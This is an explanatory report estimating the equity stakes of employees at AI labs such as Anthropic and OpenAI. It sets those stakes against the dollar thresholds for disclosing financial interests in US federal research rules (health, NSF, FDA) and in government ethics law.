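According to 金融界, investors were reportedly willing to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock in the 2026 sale, but staff sold less. The article's only explanation is that some employees expected to do better by waiting for the listing. Similarly, Dina found that almost nobody was willing to sell in July, when prices on secondary markets valued Anthropic at $1.2 trillion. A limit per person or a minimum holding period could also have kept the total down, as both did at OpenAI.

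Staff who waited to sell gained by it. The tender price was probably $25.91 a share, the price at which the Amodeis sold in the same month, and less than a third of the listing price.

The small sale is weak evidence that staff held small stakes. The 2.8 billion options and RSUs outstanding in November would have been worth about $73 billion at the April price, before exercise costs. If staff had sold the full $6 billion that buyers wanted, the sale would have equaled about 8% of that amount.

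### How much an unchanged holding grew

An employee's holding grows more slowly than the company's valuation, because the valuation also rises when the company issues new shares. Wilson gives OpenAI's March 2026 valuation as $730 billion, while other sources give $852 billion, which includes $122 billion of new investment. The share price is the same in both figures. Someone who owned 0.001% of OpenAI before the investment held $7.3 million of stock. Afterwards their stock was still worth $7.3 million, but dilution from the new shares had reduced their stake to about 0.00086% of the company.

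The next table shows the value of a holding worth $1 million at the $27 billion valuation of early 2023. The third column assumes the holding grew as fast as the valuation. The last column adjusts for the shares OpenAI sold to investors in three rounds, which raised $6.6 billion in 2024, $40 billion in 2025 and $122 billion in 2026. Each round reduces the holder's percentage stake by a fraction equal to the new money divided by the valuation, so the 2026 round cuts it by 122/852, or about 14%.

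| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Growing with the valuation | After dilution by investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $27 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| February 2024 | $86 billion | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | $5.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Mid-2025 | $300 billion | $11.1 million | $9.2 million |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $18.5 million | $15.4 million |
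| August 2026 | $852 billion | $31.6 million | $22.4 million |

These figures assume that the $157 billion and $300 billion valuations include the new money, as the $852 billion does. The last column overstates growth because OpenAI also gave staff new equity every year. If those awards diluted existing holders by a hypothetical 5% a year, the original $1 million would have grown to about $19 million by August 2026. The change from PPUs to stock may also have shifted value between holders, but the valuations don't show which holders gained.

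Staff who sold early missed later gains. By the same method, $10 million of stock sold to SoftBank in December 2024 would have been worth about $40 million in August 2026, before allowing for staff awards. The longest-serving employees gained the most, and Moneywise reports that stock held by people who joined in 2019 rose more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI's valuation may rise again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest, reduced target for a private valuation at $1.25 trillion. No one has paid that price, but at that valuation the 2023 holding would be worth up to $33 million.

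Anthropic's staff sales provide no price before May 2025, when the company was valued at $58 billion. Its valuation rose to $350 billion in the April 2026 sale and about $1.5 trillion at the November 2026 listing, a 26-fold increase in 18 months. Between April and November 2026, the valuation rose to 4.3 times its earlier level, but the share price rose to only 3.2 times. New shares account for part of the gap, and the two valuations may also count options, RSUs and convertible notes differently.

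The sixfold rise in valuation up to April and the 3.2-fold rise in share price after it multiply to about 19. If an employee had $1 million of Anthropic stock in May 2025 and kept it all, it would therefore have been worth at most about $19 million at the listing, and less after allowing for shares that Anthropic issued before April.

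## Estimates from pay data, court testimony and listed companies

OpenAI has not published a prospectus like Anthropic's. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. The company has since put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Until then, estimates of what its staff hold must come from its spending on stock pay, court testimony and what individuals say about their own equity. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are listed companies or belong to one, so the share price is public, but the number of shares a given researcher holds is not.

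### OpenAI's stock pay per employee

The most widely reported figure for OpenAI is an average of $1.5 million in stock-based compensation per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. Stock-based compensation is the accounting expense for the equity a company gives its staff. The figure comes from *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Wall Street Journal analysis by Jin, Rattner and Olson of financial data that OpenAI had shown investors. After adjusting for inflation, OpenAI's average was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they listed.

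OpenAI showed investors the data in the summer of 2025, so the figure for the year was partly a forecast. The company expected stock pay to reach 46.2% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Revenue for the year was $13.07 billion, according to audited documents cited in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Taking 46.2% of that gives $6.04 billion, or $1.51 million for each of 4,000 people. The match with the $1.5 million average suggests that the revenue forecast was good, but Zitron's figures don't list stock pay separately, so they don't confirm the 46.2%.

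The average may be too low because it assumes 4,000 employees. OpenAI had more than 2,000 in December 2024. If it reached 4,000 only towards the end of 2025, its average headcount for the year was perhaps 3,000, and the same $6.04 billion comes to about $2 million each.

Accounts filed by OpenAI's British subsidiary support the higher figure. Ingham reports that the subsidiary spent £168 million on share-based pay in 2025 and employed an average of 110 people. That is about £1.5 million per employee, or roughly $2 million at 2025 exchange rates. Filed results for a completed year are better evidence than a forecast, but 110 people in research and sales in London may not be typical of the whole company.

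OpenAI's stock pay topped $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. It reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The second-quarter amount can be estimated from two figures for OpenAI's operating loss. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* gives $12.3 billion including stock pay, and 金融界 gives $10.1 billion excluding it. Stock pay was therefore $2.2 billion, if the 金融界 figure excludes nothing else.

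The three quarters add up to about $7.1 billion, already more than in the whole of 2025. At that pace the full-year total would be about $9.5 billion, which is consistent with the increase of about $3 billion a year that OpenAI had told investors to expect. That would average $2.4 million per person if OpenAI has a workforce of 4,000, or $1.6 million if it has grown to 6,000.

US visa applications show base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's researchers, according to dev.ua, but employers don't have to list stock awards in the applications.

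### Why a year's expense is not a holding

The $1.5 million is an accounting expense, so it does not measure what an average OpenAI employee owns. Under the usual method, a company values an award on the day it grants it and spreads that value over the years in which the employee earns it. Later changes in the share price normally do not affect the expense.

Suppose that Ruth, the invented engineer from earlier, receives her 10,000 RSUs when a share is worth $10, and that they vest over four years through service alone. Her employer records an expense of $25,000 a year, or $100,000 in total. If the share price is $50 after two years, the company has recorded $50,000 for RSUs worth $500,000, half of them vested. If the RSUs also required a listing to vest, the company would normally have recorded nothing for them while it was private.

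One year's expense, then, is likely to be far below the value of the holding for someone who kept their stock while the price rose. OpenAI stock worth $1.5 million at the October 2025 price was worth about $2.2 million at the August 2026 price. For someone who sold most of their stock in a tender offer, the expense could be higher than the value of the stock they have left.

OpenAI's figures show that stock expense per employee is only loosely connected to the value of staff stakes. Its stock pay in 2024 was $4.4 billion, or 119% of revenue, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*. OpenAI had a little over 2,000 employees, so this was roughly $2 million each, more than the reported average for 2025. Yet its valuation more than tripled between the staff sales of December 2024 and October 2025, so people who kept their equity became much richer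 while the average expense apparently fell.

The expense is still a useful measure of how quickly staff acquire new equity. An employee who sells all their equity will, on average, start building another seven-figure stake within a year.

### Stakes disclosed in court

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission for personal gain. At the trial in Oakland, California, on 4 May 2026, OpenAI's president and co-founder Greg Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, Newsday reported. He agreed under questioning that he had invested none of his own money to get it, according to Local News Matters.

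A $30 billion stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation, and about 1.5 times what each Anthropic founder's stake was worth at the offer price in November. One press account, *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, gives a wider range of more than $20 billion and perhaps up to $30 billion, or 2.3% to 3.5% of the company.

Brockman's testimony is good evidence that he holds tens of billions of dollars of equity, because he was under oath and had nothing to gain from exaggerating to a jury. But the dollar figure depends on a private valuation, and OpenAI's largest staff sale came to only about $7 billion for all sellers combined.

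Brockman also disclosed stakes in two startups that Sam Altman has backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. An exclusion for stakes in one's own employer would not cover these interests because they are outside OpenAI.

The trial examined motive more closely than a conflict-of-interest rule would. Musk's lawyer asked Brockman about a private journal entry from 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). The entry is evidence that Brockman was thinking about money then, but it doesn't establish that money decided anything he did at OpenAI.

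Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said publicly that he has no ownership stake in the company, as Quartz (2026) reported during the trial. His OpenAI salary was $76,001 in 2024. Fore cites a Forbes estimate that he is worth $3.1 billion, partly from investments in companies such as Stripe, Reddit and the nuclear fusion firm Helion. A threshold for equity in OpenAI would therefore cover nearly all of its staff but not Altman, while a rule about outside interests would cover his investments in other companies.

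In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing concerns about AI safety. Ingham notes that critics suspect the company's finances were part of the reason. The delay left many of his staff waiting to sell their stock, but Altman lost nothing on stock of his own.

### What former staff report about themselves

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, departing employees risked losing vested equity if they didn't sign a promise not to disparage the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. He wrote that the equity he gave up was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. In reply to a reader, he confirmed that the family had $15 of other wealth for every $85 of equity, so by his estimate the equity was worth more than five times everything else they owned.

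Getahun reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had never enforced the provision, and the company promised not to take equity from people who refused to sign. The 85% is therefore what Kokotajlo believed he was risking when he refused, not necessarily what he lost. It is one person's rough estimate, and it gives no dollar amount to compare with a threshold. But it shows how much the loss would matter to him, which a dollar amount alone would not, since losing $1 million matters far more to someone with little else than to someone with $20 million.

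Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in vested shares, a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He can't sell them until OpenAI goes public and a further waiting period passes. If his grant was vesting evenly over four years, he had earned a sixth of it, and the whole grant was worth about $4.2 million.

Ho had vested stock to keep partly because OpenAI had relaxed its vesting rules. It cut the wait before new hires' equity starts to vest from 12 months to six in April 2025, and told staff in December that it was ending the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Under the original 12-month rule, none of his stock would have vested before he left.

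Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still has a financial interest in the industry through his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, although his warnings about AI would be unlikely to raise its value.

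Coxon's account also suggests that equity at Anthropic starts to vest after six months rather than the usual year. If that applies to staff in general, an employee with the median nine months of service had probably earned some stock by the listing.

People who speak publicly about their equity are unlikely to be typical. All three had left their labs, and two had just given up money or put it at risk on principle. Their figures are better treated as examples of what individuals can hold than as estimates of the average.

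### Stock in a larger company

A researcher at Google DeepMind receives stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet and Meta both earn most of their money from advertising, so the success of one AI model affects their share prices less than it would at Anthropic or OpenAI, where models are almost the whole business.

Suppose a test finds that a new model is dangerous, which delays its release and cuts the value of the company's AI business by 20%. A researcher with $1 million of the company's stock loses $200,000 if AI is the entire company, but only $50,000 if AI makes up a quarter of the company's value. A threshold based only on the dollar value of the stock applies equally in both cases.

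The difference is smaller for news about AI in general. In July 2026 Meta's shares fell 10% in a day, and Google's fell 8% the week before. Roytburg attributes the falls to fears that the companies paying for AI data centres would not get their money back. Either fall would have cost the researcher in the example $80,000 or more. But staff at a listed company can usually sell shares soon after they vest, so they have less reason to be "stuck" with a large stake, as Ho puts it.

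Some packages at Meta are large enough to outweigh the effect of diversification. In the summer of 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began offering top researchers and executives at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion, according to Jin, Rattner and Olson. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. If one of them held $200 million of Meta stock, a 10% fall in the share price would cost that person $20 million.

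Those figures are for offers, and the Journal's article doesn't link any amount to a named person or separate stock from cash. Such a package normally pays out over several years, so the recipient initially owns less than its headline value. The offers went to a small group, so they can't be used to estimate what an ordinary Meta researcher holds.

xAI, Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, which listed on Nasdaq in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. Equity that xAI's staff hold in the combined company depends on rockets and satellites as well as AI. SpaceX's big source of cash is its "connectivity" business, as Fortune (2026) describes it, where revenue grew 66% in the year to the second quarter.

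SpaceX's stock has been volatile despite the company's broader business. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August the shares had fallen roughly 50% from their peak of $211. A holding of 10,000 shares would have dropped from $2.1 million to about $1.05 million in less than two months.

An average per employee would be especially misleading at SpaceX because Musk's own awards are far larger than anyone else's. Gerut reports that before the listing the company gave him 1.3 billion restricted shares, which could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if he meets every target, including a human colony on Mars.

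### Estimates by lab

The table sets these figures beside those from Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's staff sales.

| Lab | Estimate | Kind of evidence | Date | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mean stake of about $43 million | Prospectus totals divided by headcount | November 2026 | High for the total, fair for the mean |
| Anthropic | Median stake of about $11 million | An investment firm's model | November 2026 | Fair; method unpublished |
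| OpenAI | Average of about $11 million received by each seller | Tender offer | October 2025 | High for cash received; excludes stock that sellers kept |
| OpenAI | $1.5 million of stock pay per employee | Data shown to investors | 2025 | Fair for yearly pay, low for holdings |
| OpenAI (UK) | £1.5 million of stock pay per employee | Filed accounts | 2025 | High for yearly pay, but only 110 people |
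| OpenAI | Brockman: $20 billion to $30 billion | Sworn testimony | May 2026 | High for the rough size |
| OpenAI | Altman: no stake | His public statements | May 2026 | Fair |
| OpenAI | Ho: about $700,000 | His own account | July 2026 | Fair, for one person |
| OpenAI | Kokotajlo: at least 85% of household wealth | His own account | 2024 | Fair as a proportion; no dollar value |
| Meta | Offers of hundreds of millions of dollars, rarely $1 billion | Press report | Summer 2025 | Low for holdings; a few recruits only |
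| Google DeepMind | No estimate per person | Public share price only | 2026 | – |
| xAI (SpaceX) | No estimate per person | Public share price only | 2026 | – |

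## Thresholds in federally funded research

Three sets of federal research rules have dollar thresholds for equity: $5,000 for health research funded by the Public Health Service, $10,000 for research funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), and $50,000 for clinical trials that companies submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Exceeding any of these thresholds leads to disclosure and a review, not automatic exclusion from the research. The rules differ most on equity in a person's own employer, which is the kind AI lab staff hold.

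### The health research rule, step by step

The health rule works through the institution that receives the money, which may be a university, a hospital or a company. It covers everyone responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of the research, whatever their job title, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. These investigators must disclose their significant financial interests to the institution by the time it applies for funding, then update the disclosure every year and within 30 days of discovering or acquiring a new interest. They must include what their spouse and dependent children own.

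For a listed company, the $5,000 threshold applies to the combined value of equity and the past year's payments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave an example when it proposed the current threshold (Federal Register, 2010). An investigator has received $3,000 in consulting fees from a drug company, and her husband owns $2,500 of its stock. The total of $5,500 exceeds the threshold, so she must disclose both. She must also disclose her stock options in a private biotechnology start-up with early-stage products, whatever the options are worth.

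Investigators value a holding as of the day they disclose it, so a change in the share price can move it across the threshold. Sixty Anthropic shares were worth $4,980 at the offer price, $5,830 at the first day's close and $4,915 on 24 November. An investigator who owns Anthropic only through an index fund has nothing to disclose, because the rule excludes income from funds whose investments the investigator doesn't control.

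The rule's definition of equity lists stock and stock options but not RSUs, so an institution would have to decide whether an unvested RSU is an "other ownership interest". One reason to include it is that the rule defines a financial interest as anything of monetary value, even if the value is hard to establish.

Next, an official at the institution decides whether the interest is related to the funded research. It is related if the research could affect the interest or the finances of the company it is in. A study comparing the medical advice of several chatbots would probably meet this test for an investigator who owned Anthropic stock.

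The official then decides whether the interest could "directly and significantly" affect the research. HHS's final rule, *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), explains that "significantly" means the effect is material. HHS declined to list examples of qualifying interests because conflicts depend on context. Two universities could therefore reach different decisions about the same $6,000 of stock.

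If the official finds a conflict, the institution must put a management plan in place and report the conflict to the funder before spending any of the grant. For conflicts it identifies later, it has 60 days. The report names the investigator and the company, describes the plan and gives the approximate value of the interest. Institutions may report the value in bands, which are $50,000 wide for all values above $100,000. For a conflict involving $44 million of stock, the report would therefore give the value to within $50,000.

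When a senior member of the project staff has such a conflict, the institution must post the investigator's name, the company and the approximate value of the interest on a public website, or supply them within five business days of a written request.

If an investigator fails to disclose an interest that turns out to be a conflict, the institution must review the past research for bias within 120 days of determining that the investigator broke the rule. If it finds bias, it must notify the funder and report the harm and its plan to address it.

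The June 2026 edition of the regulation has the same dollar threshold as in 2011, and this part of the regulation was last amended in October 2024. The main change in 2026 was at another agency, the Department of Energy, which published a conflict-of-interest rule in July, two years after proposing to turn its interim policy into a regulation (DOE 2026). The rule text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, has the same $5,000 threshold for payments and listed equity.

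### How the figure became $5,000

HHS first proposed a $5,000 threshold in June 1994. Many commenters thought it was too low, and most of those suggested $10,000. *Objectivity in Research* (1995), the National Institutes of Health's reprint of the final rule, gives one reason for accepting the higher figure. State universities in California, and some others, had found that interests of up to $10,000 did not raise concerns about conflicts. HHS adopted $10,000 and did not take up a suggestion to adjust the threshold for inflation.

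The lower figure returned after Congress told the department, in its appropriations act for 2010, to amend the rules "for the purpose of strengthening Federal and institutional oversight". The department considered keeping the threshold at about $10,000 but thought this would be inconsistent with Congress's instruction. Most people who addressed the question in an earlier consultation also wanted a lower figure. The Federal Register notice adds that knowing about smaller interests, even those that aren't conflicts themselves, can help an institution manage an investigator's larger interests.

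The department also considered a $100 threshold. It cited social-science research showing that gifts of negligible value can influence behaviour, and noted that the Affordable Care Act had just required drug companies to report most payments and gifts to doctors of $10 or more. But investigators would have had to update their disclosures every time they acquired a trivial interest, and it judged that this burden would outweigh the benefit.

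HHS chose $5,000 as a compromise between more information and less paperwork. It had no evidence that people's judgement changes at that amount, and it acknowledged that few studies had examined how the exact value of an interest affects research. In the final rule, HHS pointed out that a $5,000 reporting level doesn't imply that smaller interests create no conflict.

US consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1995 and 2011, so halving the dollar threshold cut its real value by about two-thirds. Because the threshold is not adjusted for inflation, its real value has kept falling since.

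The department received 136 comments on the 2010 proposal. Some commenters supported the proposed $5,000 threshold, others wanted to keep $10,000, and many wanted $100 or zero. Several thought the department had underestimated the cost of compliance. In response, it raised its estimates of the time that training, disclosure and review would take, but it kept the $5,000 threshold.

A broader objection was that the changes would discourage researchers from working with industry. The Association of American Universities' *Proposed Revisions to DHHS Conflict of Interest Policies* (2010) compiled concerns about the effect on commercializing research. HHS answered that the rule was meant to help collaborations with industry by making them more transparent.

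Other commenters argued that too little research had shown financial conflicts harming federally funded studies, which made it hard to know whether the measures would work. The department conceded that the research was limited but said the rules had always been "proactive rather than reactive". It pointed to press reports of alleged bias and a 2009 finding by its inspector general that institutions had weaknesses in handling conflicts. This is a reasonable defence of a disclosure requirement, which is a small burden on each investigator, but it would be a weaker defence of a rule that forced people to sell their stock.

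### The NSF and FDA rules compared

The NSF and FDA thresholds are higher than $5,000, and the rules also differ in what they count and who has to report it.

| | Health research rule | NSF | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity in a listed company | Over $5,000, including the past year's payments | Over $10,000 or over 5% of the company | Over $50,000 |
| Equity in an unlisted company | Any amount | Over $10,000 or over 5% of the company | Generally any amount |
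| Payments | Over $5,000 in a year | Over $10,000 in a year | Over $25,000 |
| Who reports | Investigator to institution | Investigator to institution | Company seeking approval to FDA |
| Who hears of a conflict outside the institution | The funder, and often the public | NSF, in exceptional cases | FDA |

NSF's *Chapter IX*, part of its guide for grant recipients, exempts an investigator's equity interest from disclosure only if it is worth no more than $10,000 and is no more than 5% of the company. When NSF adopted this test in 1995, it gave the example of an investigator with a $20,000 interest amounting to 1% of a company, who would have to disclose the interest if the research might affect it.

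The 5% limit matters only at companies worth $200,000 or less, because 5% of a larger company is more than $10,000. At Anthropic or OpenAI, anyone who exceeds the 5% limit therefore also exceeds the $10,000 limit.

NSF applies the same test to unlisted companies, using a "reasonable" estimate of the stock's market value. For example, a university researcher who holds $8,000 of OpenAI stock, valued at the latest buyback price, and receives no payments from the company would not have to disclose the stock on an NSF grant. On a health grant, she would have to disclose it if it appeared related to her university work.

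The NSF policy applies to organisations with more than 50 employees and leaves most decisions to them. An organisation tells NSF about a conflict only if it cannot manage the conflict satisfactorily or is letting the research proceed without restrictions. It may allow unrestricted research if restrictions would be either ineffective or unfair, and the benefits of the research outweigh the possible harm. Institutions with health grants must report every conflict they find, unless they eliminate it before spending the money. NIH traces this rule to a statute that requires reports on clinical research. The department extended the requirement to all the research it funds so that institutions would not need two systems.

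The NSF guide may soon change. The agency postponed a new edition in December 2025, then drafted a replacement and took public comments on it from 24 June to 24 August 2026 (NSF, 2026). In September, *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026) reported that a federation of biology societies supported the draft's aim of reducing paperwork but wanted several provisions changed.

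The FDA rule covers the evidence a company submits when it asks the agency to approve a drug or medical device, and isn't a condition of funding. The company must report on the doctors and researchers who treated or assessed patients in the main trials. The $50,000 threshold in FDA's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998) applies to stock in the trial's sponsor held at any time during the trial or in the year after it ends. The June 2026 edition still has the 1998 figure.

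The $25,000 payment threshold applies to money from the sponsor beyond the cost of running trials, such as consulting retainers and research grants. FDA originally proposed $5,000. *FDA Raises Financial Disclosure Threshold of Payments to Investigators to $25,000*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that the agency expected fewer than 10% of applications to need a disclosure under the final rule.

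The FDA rule sets no minimum for some interests. One is a patent or similar right in the product. Another is pay that could be higher if the trial succeeds, which FDA defines to include equity in the sponsor given as compensation. A sponsor that paid an outside doctor $1,000 in its own stock to run a trial would have to disclose the arrangement, even though $1,000 is far below $50,000. FDA thus treats stock given as pay for a trial more strictly than stock the doctor bought independently. AI labs also pay the people who test their models partly in stock, but the FDA rule doesn't apply to AI models in general or require disclosure of stakes held by a sponsor's employees.

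When assessing a disclosed interest, the FDA may consider how much the stock could rise if the product is approved. It also considers the trial's design, and a large stake is less worrying if the trial had many investigators, most without such interests, or if someone other than the investigator measured the results. If doubts remain, the agency can audit the data, ask for another analysis or an independent study, or refuse to rely on the trial.

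Some commenters in 2010 asked for a single threshold across the agencies. HHS replied that federal disclosure rules differed too much in nature and scope for this to be feasible at the time. The same $30,000 of listed stock can therefore count as significant under the rules of NSF and a health funder but fall below the FDA's equity threshold. None of the three thresholds is a general federal standard for stock holdings.

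### Equity in one's own employer

The health rule, as published in the eCFR, excludes "any ownership interest in the Institution" when the investigator's employer is a business. It separately excludes the investigator's salary and other pay from that employer. Neither exclusion has a dollar limit.

When the ownership exclusion began in 1995, it covered only applicants to the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives federal research money to small firms, and its sister programme for technology transfer. Some commenters questioned it even then. NIH replied that funding agencies could already see such ownership interests from the application. That is plausible for such small firms, because the average firm with an award from the health agencies had about 20 employees, according to HHS, and many had one to three. A reader of the application could reasonably assume that the lead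 researcher owned much of the company.

In 2010 the department proposed extending the exclusion to every for-profit institution. It wrote in the Federal Register that ownership in one's own company is generally "an inherent and understood financial interest" and that the institution is already in a position to know about it. The final rule adopted the change, but institutions may still require more disclosure in their own policies.

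The second reason justifies excusing employees from disclosing the stock to the institution, but the exclusion also removes the health rule's later steps. If the stock doesn't count as a significant financial interest, the rule doesn't require the institution to assess it, write a management plan, report its value to the funder or make that value public, even though the funder and the public don't have the employer's records.

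The department's other reason, that everyone understands the interest, is only partly true of a large company. An outsider can guess that an Anthropic employee owns Anthropic stock but cannot tell whether the stake is worth $1 million or $100 million. Knowing that the stake exists is not enough if its size matters, as the dollar ranges in the reports to funders imply.

HHS explained that the exclusion covers an investigator's equity in a for-profit company only when that company is applying for or receiving the funding for the research in which the investigator is taking part. Suppose a university receives a health grant and an Anthropic employee helps design the study, but none of the money goes to Anthropic. The employee can still count as an investigator, because the definition depends on what a person does in the study. They would then have to disclose their Anthropic stock if it appeared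 related to their professional responsibilities. They could leave the stock out if Anthropic itself received the grant.

The exclusion also does not carry over to a new job. Andrew Ho left OpenAI with about $700,000 in vested shares. If he joined a federally funded health study at a university and the shares appeared related to his work there, he would have to disclose them. Because OpenAI is unlisted, he would have to disclose even a single share.

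NSF still exempts investigators' ownership interests in their own organisation only if the organisation is applying under one of the small-business programmes. Those programmes are open to companies with fewer than 500 employees, and Anthropic had about 5,300 in September 2026. If Anthropic took an ordinary NSF grant, its researchers would apparently have to disclose to the company any Anthropic shareholding worth more than $10,000 when the research might affect the company's finances.

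Anthropic could object that NSF also exempts "salary, royalties or other remuneration" from the applicant, and that stock awards are remuneration. This reading is plausible for unvested RSUs but harder to defend for shares an employee already owns, because the policy treats ownership separately and exempts it only for small businesses.

FDA handles employees differently. The company seeking approval must list all clinical investigators in the covered trials and identify those who are full-time or part-time employees of the sponsor. It must disclose the financial interests of each investigator who is "not a full-time or part-time employee". FDA therefore knows which investigators work for the sponsor but does not receive the value of their stock. The regulation includes no reason for the difference.

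Because the sponsor identifies its employees, FDA knows they have an interest in the result and can take account of it when assessing the trial. But the sponsor lists an employee with $10 million of its stock the same way as an employee with none, while it would have to report an outside doctor with $51,000 of stock.

### What authors declare in published papers

An institution's plan for managing a conflict can require the investigator to disclose it when publishing the research. The health rule does not require this of an employee whose stock falls under its exclusion, so any public disclosure depends on the policy of the journal or conference.

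Medical journals commonly follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which list employment and stock ownership as separate financial relationships. The committee's disclosure form has its own entry for stock and stock options, with no minimum value, so authors who name their employer still have to report any stock they hold in it. They name the company but don't have to give the value of the holding. Drug company scientists often state both their employment and their stock ownership in their papers.

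In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to declare funding for the work and competing interests outside it. This wording fits a university author with a consulting contract better than a lab employee, whose stock comes from the same employer that paid for the research. A lab author could read it as allowing the affiliation printed under the title to suffice. Readers would then know that the author works for Anthropic or OpenAI and could guess that the author holds equity, but would have no indication of how much.

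## Thresholds for government officials and advisory committees

A US government official who works on a matter that affects their own stock may be committing a crime under section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, even if they own only one share. Dollar thresholds appear only in exemptions from this law, and none of the exemptions for small shareholdings covers shares in an unlisted company such as OpenAI.

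### What section 208 prohibits

*Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (govinfo) bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Taking part includes recommending, advising and investigating as well as deciding. For an official who tests AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's hub for evaluating advanced models, writing up the results would normally count, even if someone more senior decides what to do about them.

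A "particular matter" is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a distinct class of them. A contract with Anthropic qualifies, and so does a safety rule for companies that develop frontier models. A plan to raise productivity across the economy does not, even if AI companies would benefit.

The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) explains that the matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's finances. An older official summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, describes this as a close causal link between the government's action and the interest. A gain that depends on a series of guesses about the market is not enough. Once the link exists, however, the size of the gain or loss is irrelevant, so an official with one OpenAI share would have to stay out of a decision on whether to buy OpenAI's services.

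Under Section 208, an official's interests also include those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organisation that the official serves as a director or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job. Stephen Miller, then a senior White House adviser, stayed out of AI and space policy for months because his wife worked for SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, according to Political Wire's *The End of Stephen Miller’s Recusals* (2026). The White House counsel had directed the recusals, which ended on 9 November 2026, just after Miller became chief of staff.

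A violation carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if it was wilful. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two in fiscal year 2026. The law works mostly through ethics officials, who review appointees' holdings in advance and tell them what to sell or avoid.

### The exemptions for small holdings

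Congress let the Office of Government Ethics exempt interests that are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect an official's work. The office's regulation (5 CFR part 2640) sets three limits for stock in listed companies. Each applies to the combined holdings of the official, their spouse and their minor children.

| Type of matter | Example | Largest exempt holding | Anthropic shares at $83 |
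|---|---|---|---|
| The company is a party | A contract with Anthropic | $15,000 in all the affected companies that are parties | 180 |
| The company is affected but is not a party | A contract dispute involving one of Anthropic's suppliers | $25,000 in all affected companies | 301 |
| The matter applies to a whole class | A safety rule for frontier AI developers | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of them | 301 |

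Suppose an official's household owns $20,000 of stock in each of Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic. No single holding exceeds $25,000, but together they total $60,000, so the official cannot help write a safety rule that affects all three companies. Selling $10,000 of stock in any of them would bring the total down to the $50,000 limit. Before working on a contract with Anthropic alone, the official would have to sell at least $5,000 of Anthropic stock.

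A holding above the limit disqualifies the official completely. Under the regulation, all of a $15,100 stock holding counts as a conflict, not just the $100 above the limit.

The government raised the lowest limit from $5,000 to $15,000 (Federal Register, 2002). US consumer prices have risen by more than 80% since then, so the limit would be about $27,000 today if it had been adjusted for inflation. The $15,000 exemption does not cover stocks that an agency forbids its staff to own. For example, staff at the regulator of national banks may not own shares in commercial banks, so an employee who buys $2,000 of bank stock cannot rely on the exemption (*5 C.F.R. § 2640.204 Prohibited financial interests*, online copy by Chan Robles).

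The rules are looser for investment funds. An official can hold any amount of a diversified mutual fund, even if the fund owns shares in the companies affected. The limit for funds that concentrate on one sector, such as AI, is $50,000 in total across that sector.

### Unlisted shares, options and RSUs

The stock exemptions apply only to a "publicly traded security". Shares meet this definition only if they are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and traded on an exchange (govinfo, 2021). The Office of Government Ethics applies the same condition to American depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares in a foreign company, so the receipt itself must meet the definition.

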